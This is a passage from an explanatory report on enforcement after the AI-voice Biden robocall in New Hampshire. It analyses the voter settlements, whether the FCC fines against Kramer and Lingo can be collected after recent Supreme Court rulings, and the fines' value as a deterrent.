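Fining a carrier can make it harder to reach voters with such a recording by phone, but attestation rules don't help if someone posts it on social media, because there is no phone call to sign. The rules also place no duties on ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice.

### The voters' settlements

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and several individual voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting in federal court in early 2024. They relied on the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating voters, as well as the TCPA and state election law. Two of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, and it refused in March 2025. Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the voters, says two settlements resolved the claims against all three companies, one with Lingo and the other with Life and Voice Broadcasting.

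Life and Voice Broadcasting signed their settlement on 9 May 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the calls had the potential to intimidate voters. The judgment requires the companies to obtain a signed attestation for each caller ID and use software to check that the client who signed it is the one using the number. An employee must also listen to every recorded message before the calls go out. If the companies find a spoofed number or an intimidating message, they must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse to work with the client again and alert the authorities. The judgment requires no payment to the voters, and each side pays its own legal costs.

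These terms, unlike Lingo's decree, cover the content of calls. They also apply to the companies that were better placed to spot the fake. Voice Broadcasting had the recording and had added a sentence to it, but the FCC ended its investigation with cases against only Kramer and Lingo.

The signed attestation still relies on the client's word, and Kramer might well have signed one for Sullivan's number. The requirement to listen is more promising, because an employee who heard the president telling Democrats to stay home, in a message ordered by a consultant, would have had good reason to ask whether Biden had approved it.

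## Whether the fines can be collected and deter others

Kramer had until 30 October 2024 to pay his $6 million fine and has refused. Lingo agreed to a payment schedule for its $1 million. The difference has more to do with the government's power over someone who ignores an FCC order than with the size of the penalties. That power is more limited than the order's wording suggests.

### What happens when someone does not pay

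Kramer's order warned that if he did not pay by the deadline, the FCC could refer his case to the Justice Department for a suit under section 504(a) of the Communications Act. The FCC cannot bring that suit itself. The department may sue within five years of the order but does not have to, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). For Kramer, that period ends in late September 2029.

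Until the Justice Department sues and wins, refusing to pay has very few consequences. The fine accrues no interest or late penalties, and the FCC cannot seize property or put a lien on it. The agency also cannot use the unpaid order against the person in its other proceedings, though it may consider the underlying facts again. A phone company might still hesitate to defy its regulator, but Kramer, a political consultant, has much less reason to.

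The government can often collect an ordinary debt without a lawsuit by withholding a tax refund or another federal payment. In HWG's *Client Alert Update*, Patel, Neal and Aqua (2026) argue that it probably cannot do this for FCC fines, because an order that creates no obligation to pay is hard to call a debt. The Supreme Court did not rule on that point, but the conclusion follows naturally from its reasoning.

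Collecting a fine therefore depends on the Justice Department. If it declines to sue, the fine is "effectively unenforceable", according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Loyaan Egal, who ran the FCC's Enforcement Bureau during both robocall cases, wrote that analysis with two other lawyers. The three expect the department to consider the evidence, its own resources and its other priorities. The evidence against Kramer is strong, since he described much of the scheme to investigators in a recorded interview. It is much less clear whether he has anything close to $6 million.

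In June 2025, the month he was acquitted, Kramer refused to pay the FCC's fine. In November a court ordered him to pay three voters as well, and an Associated Press story in Insurance Journal reported that he was refusing to pay either the fine or the voters. The FCC did not respond to the AP's questions. By early December 2026, neither the FCC nor the Justice Department appeared to have announced a payment, a referral or a lawsuit, although the FCC could have referred the case without announcing it.

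### The dispute over jury trials

In June 2024, between the FCC's notice against Kramer and its final order, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Seventh Amendment gives the accused a right to a jury in such cases. The Court relied mainly on the penalties being meant to punish, and also cited the close relationship between securities fraud and common-law fraud. Both points were awkward for the FCC, which had built much of its case against Kramer on the elements of common-law fraud.

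Four mobile carriers used *Jarkesy* to attack fines that the FCC had imposed in 2024 over their handling of customers' location data. They paid first and then appealed, and the appeals courts disagreed, as the Congressional Research Service describes:

| Carrier | Fine (approximate) | Appeals court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $57 million | Fifth Circuit | Fine thrown out |
| Verizon | $47 million | Second Circuit | Fine upheld |
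| T-Mobile | $80 million | D.C. Circuit | Fine upheld |
| Sprint | $12 million | D.C. Circuit | Fine upheld |

The Fifth Circuit thought a jury trial in a collection suit came too late, because the FCC would already have found the facts and decided the punishment. The other two courts thought that trial was enough.

The Supreme Court agreed with them in June 2026. The SEC could garnish wages to collect its penalties, while the FCC has to wait for the Justice Department to win in court.

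Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, accepted this reading of the law for future cases but thought AT&T and Verizon deserved relief. In its orders, the FCC had declared them liable in capital letters and told them to pay within 30 days, so they had good reason to think payment was compulsory. Kramer's order contains the same wording. The fines were constitutional because a carrier could get a jury trial in a section 504 suit, but Thomas pointed out that no carrier had ever received one by the time the two companies paid.

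The ruling leaves the order against Kramer in place but improves his position if the department sues to collect. Some courts had refused to let defendants in collection suits dispute the FCC's view of the law. One was the Fifth Circuit, which covers New Orleans, where the Associated Press says Kramer lives. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that a trial de novo covers legal questions as well as facts. Kramer could therefore contest the FCC's position that there can be intent to defraud even if nobody relied on the lie. He could probably challenge the amount too, though Patel and colleagues note that the Court left open how a jury should set it.

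The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now decline to pay and wait to be sued. The Justice Department would then have more cases to choose from, including some much larger than Kramer's.

Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from Kramer's order without explaining why, but his reason was almost certainly the Supreme Court's *Jarkesy* ruling. Radio World reported that in August 2024 he wrote that he was "obligated to dissent" from any monetary forfeiture until the FCC worked out the limits of its authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) quoted the same statement less than three weeks before the Kramer vote. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2025), Simington opposed every fine that came before him after *Jarkesy*. His dissent therefore doesn't indicate that he doubted the case against Kramer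 in particular, and the Supreme Court has since rejected the constitutional objection behind it.

### Lingo's instalments

Lingo's consent decree avoided these difficulties. It divided the $1 million into four instalments, the last due in August 2025. Lingo also accepted the sum as a debt and gave up its right to a trial de novo. If it stopped paying, the government would mainly have to show that an instalment was missing, without having to prove the false attestations to a jury. The government could presumably also withhold federal payments to Lingo, which it probably cannot do to Kramer.

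There is little public evidence that Lingo paid. Jessica Rosenworcel, who then chaired the FCC, wrote in September 2024 of the carrier "ultimately paying $1,000,000", but the last instalment was still eleven months away. Neither side appears to have since confirmed the final payment or reported a missed one. Lingo probably did pay, because it needs the FCC's permission to operate, it has to report to the agency until 2027, and the bureau had already threatened to cut it off from other networks.

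### The record in other robocall cases

The closest precedent for a suit against Kramer is the case of Scott Rhodes, a Montana man whom the FCC fined more than $9.9 million in 2021. The Justice Department, which sued him in federal court in Montana, said he had made 4,959 spoofed calls with the intent to cause harm. The fine was about $2,000 per call, the same rate as Kramer's.

The court ordered Rhodes to pay nearly $10 million and barred him from further violations. The case shows that the Justice Department will sometimes pursue an individual over a few thousand calls, and that it can win. The Congressional Research Service writes that the department "recovered" the penalty in 2024, but the department announced a judgment, which establishes what Rhodes owes but not whether he has paid it or can.

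There appears to be no public record of the federal government collecting the fines in two other well-known robocall cases. In 2021 the FCC fined the Texas telemarketers John Spiller and Jakob Mears, who ran Rising Eagle, $225 million for spoofed calls. It also fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman about $5.1 million for 2020 calls about voting by mail, the Associated Press reported.

The FCC's overall record of collecting robocall fines is also poor. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the more than $208 million in robocall fines it had issued since 2015, or about three cents per $1,000 (cited in techyes, 2019). According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. The government collected none of the penalties imposed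 in 2023 during that year, though fines issued late in the year may not have been due before it ended.

The Justice Department often cannot find the people responsible or decides that other cases matter more. Kramer can be found, since he answers reporters' emails, but he might not have the money to pay, and then winning in court would not help much. In 2024 the department obtained a $10 million penalty against a company that had facilitated billions of illegal robocalls, but the order suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

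A bill introduced in March 2025 would let the FCC sue in its own name if the attorney general had not done so within 120 days of a referral, according to LegisTrack's *FCC Legal Enforcement Act*. The agency would have to give priority to penalties above $25 million, so Kramer's $6 million fine would not be a priority. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described this kind of power as something Congress could grant. The power would address the Justice Department's reluctance to sue but would not help the FCC collect from defendants who cannot pay.

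### The voters' judgment against Kramer

Kramer also owes a much smaller sum that is legally more secure. On 21 November 2025 a federal court in New Hampshire ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters, $22,500 in total. The plaintiffs in the League of Women Voters' lawsuit had settled with the three companies and then asked for a default judgment against Kramer, according to the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). He had never answered the complaint, and the court found against him on all four counts.

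Kramer told the Associated Press that he had not responded to the civil suit because a jury had already acquitted him. But the plaintiffs sued in March 2024, according to the League of Women Voters, about fifteen months before the verdict. An acquittal also would not have excused him from answering a civil suit.

The FCC's fine is more than 260 times larger than the voters' award, but only the voters have a court judgment so far. They can ask the court to help them collect without first proving their case to a jury. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People, which represented the voters, said they would explore further steps if Kramer did not pay.

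The court also permanently barred Kramer from running similar schemes anywhere in the country. Free Speech For People quotes the injunction as covering any "deceptive and coercive robocall campaign" that intimidates or tries to intimidate voters. This may restrain him more than the money he was ordered to pay, because he risks being held in contempt of court if he defies the injunction, even if he cannot pay. The injunction does not bind anyone else planning a similar scheme. The League's Caren Short called the decision a "critical precedent", which seems too strong for a default judgment, since nobody had argued the other side.

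### A worked example of deterrence

A fine deters a calculating person only if its expected cost is higher than what they hope to gain. As a rough estimate:

expected cost = chance of getting caught × chance of having to pay once caught × amount the government can collect

The example below compares a consultant like Kramer with a carrier like Lingo. It uses the actual penalties and a 20% chance of payment, which is close to the two-in-nine rate at which the Justice Department pursued referred cases. The other figures are assumptions.

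| | Consultant | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $6,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Amount the government can collect | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of getting caught | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of having to pay once caught | 20% | 95% |
| Expected cost | $48,000 | $95,000 |

On these numbers, the carrier's penalty is one-sixth the size of the consultant's but deters about twice as much. If the consultant had $6 million, his expected cost would be $960,000. Because he does not, tripling the fine to $18 million would not change his expected cost, while doubling the chance of collection would raise it from $48,000 to $96,000. For someone in this position, the FCC's choice to base the fine on 3,000 or 9,581 calls therefore matters much less than the Justice Department's decision whether to sue.

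The fine's main weakness as a deterrent to carriers is the low chance of getting caught, since most false attestations probably never lead to an investigation. Raising that chance from 10% to 30% would raise the expected cost of the fine to $285,000. The threat of disconnection may matter more. If a carrier's business is worth $20 million, a 1% chance of losing it adds $200,000 in expected cost, over twice that of the fine at a 10% chance of getting caught.

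A fine is also less likely to deter a consultant who wants publicity, because getting caught brings him some of it. If he values that attention at more than $48,000, the fine in this example will not stop him. Kramer told the podcast that "everyone was watching" in the days after the calls, and he testified at his trial that the calls were his "one good deed this year". But his five weeks of silence suggest that he did not simply want to be found out.

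The criminal charges were probably a much stronger deterrent than the fine, since Kramer faced decades in prison if convicted. His acquittal weakens that threat somewhat, although another jury might decide differently and most people would want to avoid a trial whatever the verdict.

The calculation also assumes that people know the real odds. Someone who has only seen headlines about a $6 million fine may be deterred even if nobody ever collects it. This is the best argument for large fines that go unpaid, but it depends on people not finding out that they go unpaid. Political consultants can ask a lawyer, who since June 2026 can cite a Supreme Court opinion in which the Court said that the order does not oblige anyone to pay.

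### Officials' claims and conduct since 2024

When the FCC finalised the fine, Rosenworcel warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay". Life had named Kramer within 17 days of the calls, but he has not paid. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, predicted that the fine would send "a strong deterrent signal". Kathy Sullivan had told Fortune (2024) in May that she hoped Kramer was learning there was "a steep price" for trying to rig an election. All three spoke before it was clear that Kramer would refuse to pay.

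Lingo's penalty has not kept other carriers out of trouble with the FCC. In April 2026 the agency sought $4.5 million from an Orlando provider for letting in foreign robocalls that appeared to spoof the numbers of real banks, according to *FCC Seeks $4.5M Fine Against Fla. Provider Over Robocalls* (Cole, 2026). One case, still an allegation at that stage, cannot show whether the penalty deters others, because companies that quietly tightened their checks after the Lingo case would not make the news.

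Deterrence also depends on what people expect the FCC to do next. The Associated Press reported that the agency was developing rules on AI in campaigns when Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, and that it has since shown signs of moving toward looser regulation. A caller whose caller ID shows an accurate number might reasonably expect less trouble from the FCC in 2026 than in 2024, despite Kramer's fine.

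Even if nobody has copied Kramer, that would be weak evidence that the fine deterred others, because schemes like this were already rare. If one would occur every five years on average without any fine, the chance of seeing none in the 26 months after Kramer's order would still be about 65%.

A quiet period could also have other causes. New Hampshire announced Kramer's indictment on the same day the FCC proposed his fine, and several states have passed laws against deepfakes of candidates. The calls also did not obviously work, since Biden won the primary on write-in votes. Someone who wants to spread a fake recording may find it easier to post it online.

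Some copycats could also have gone unnoticed. Kramer's calls came to light quickly because he displayed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a well-connected Democrat, who went to the attorney general the next morning. If a copycat had displayed a disconnected number, it would have had no owner to report the calls.
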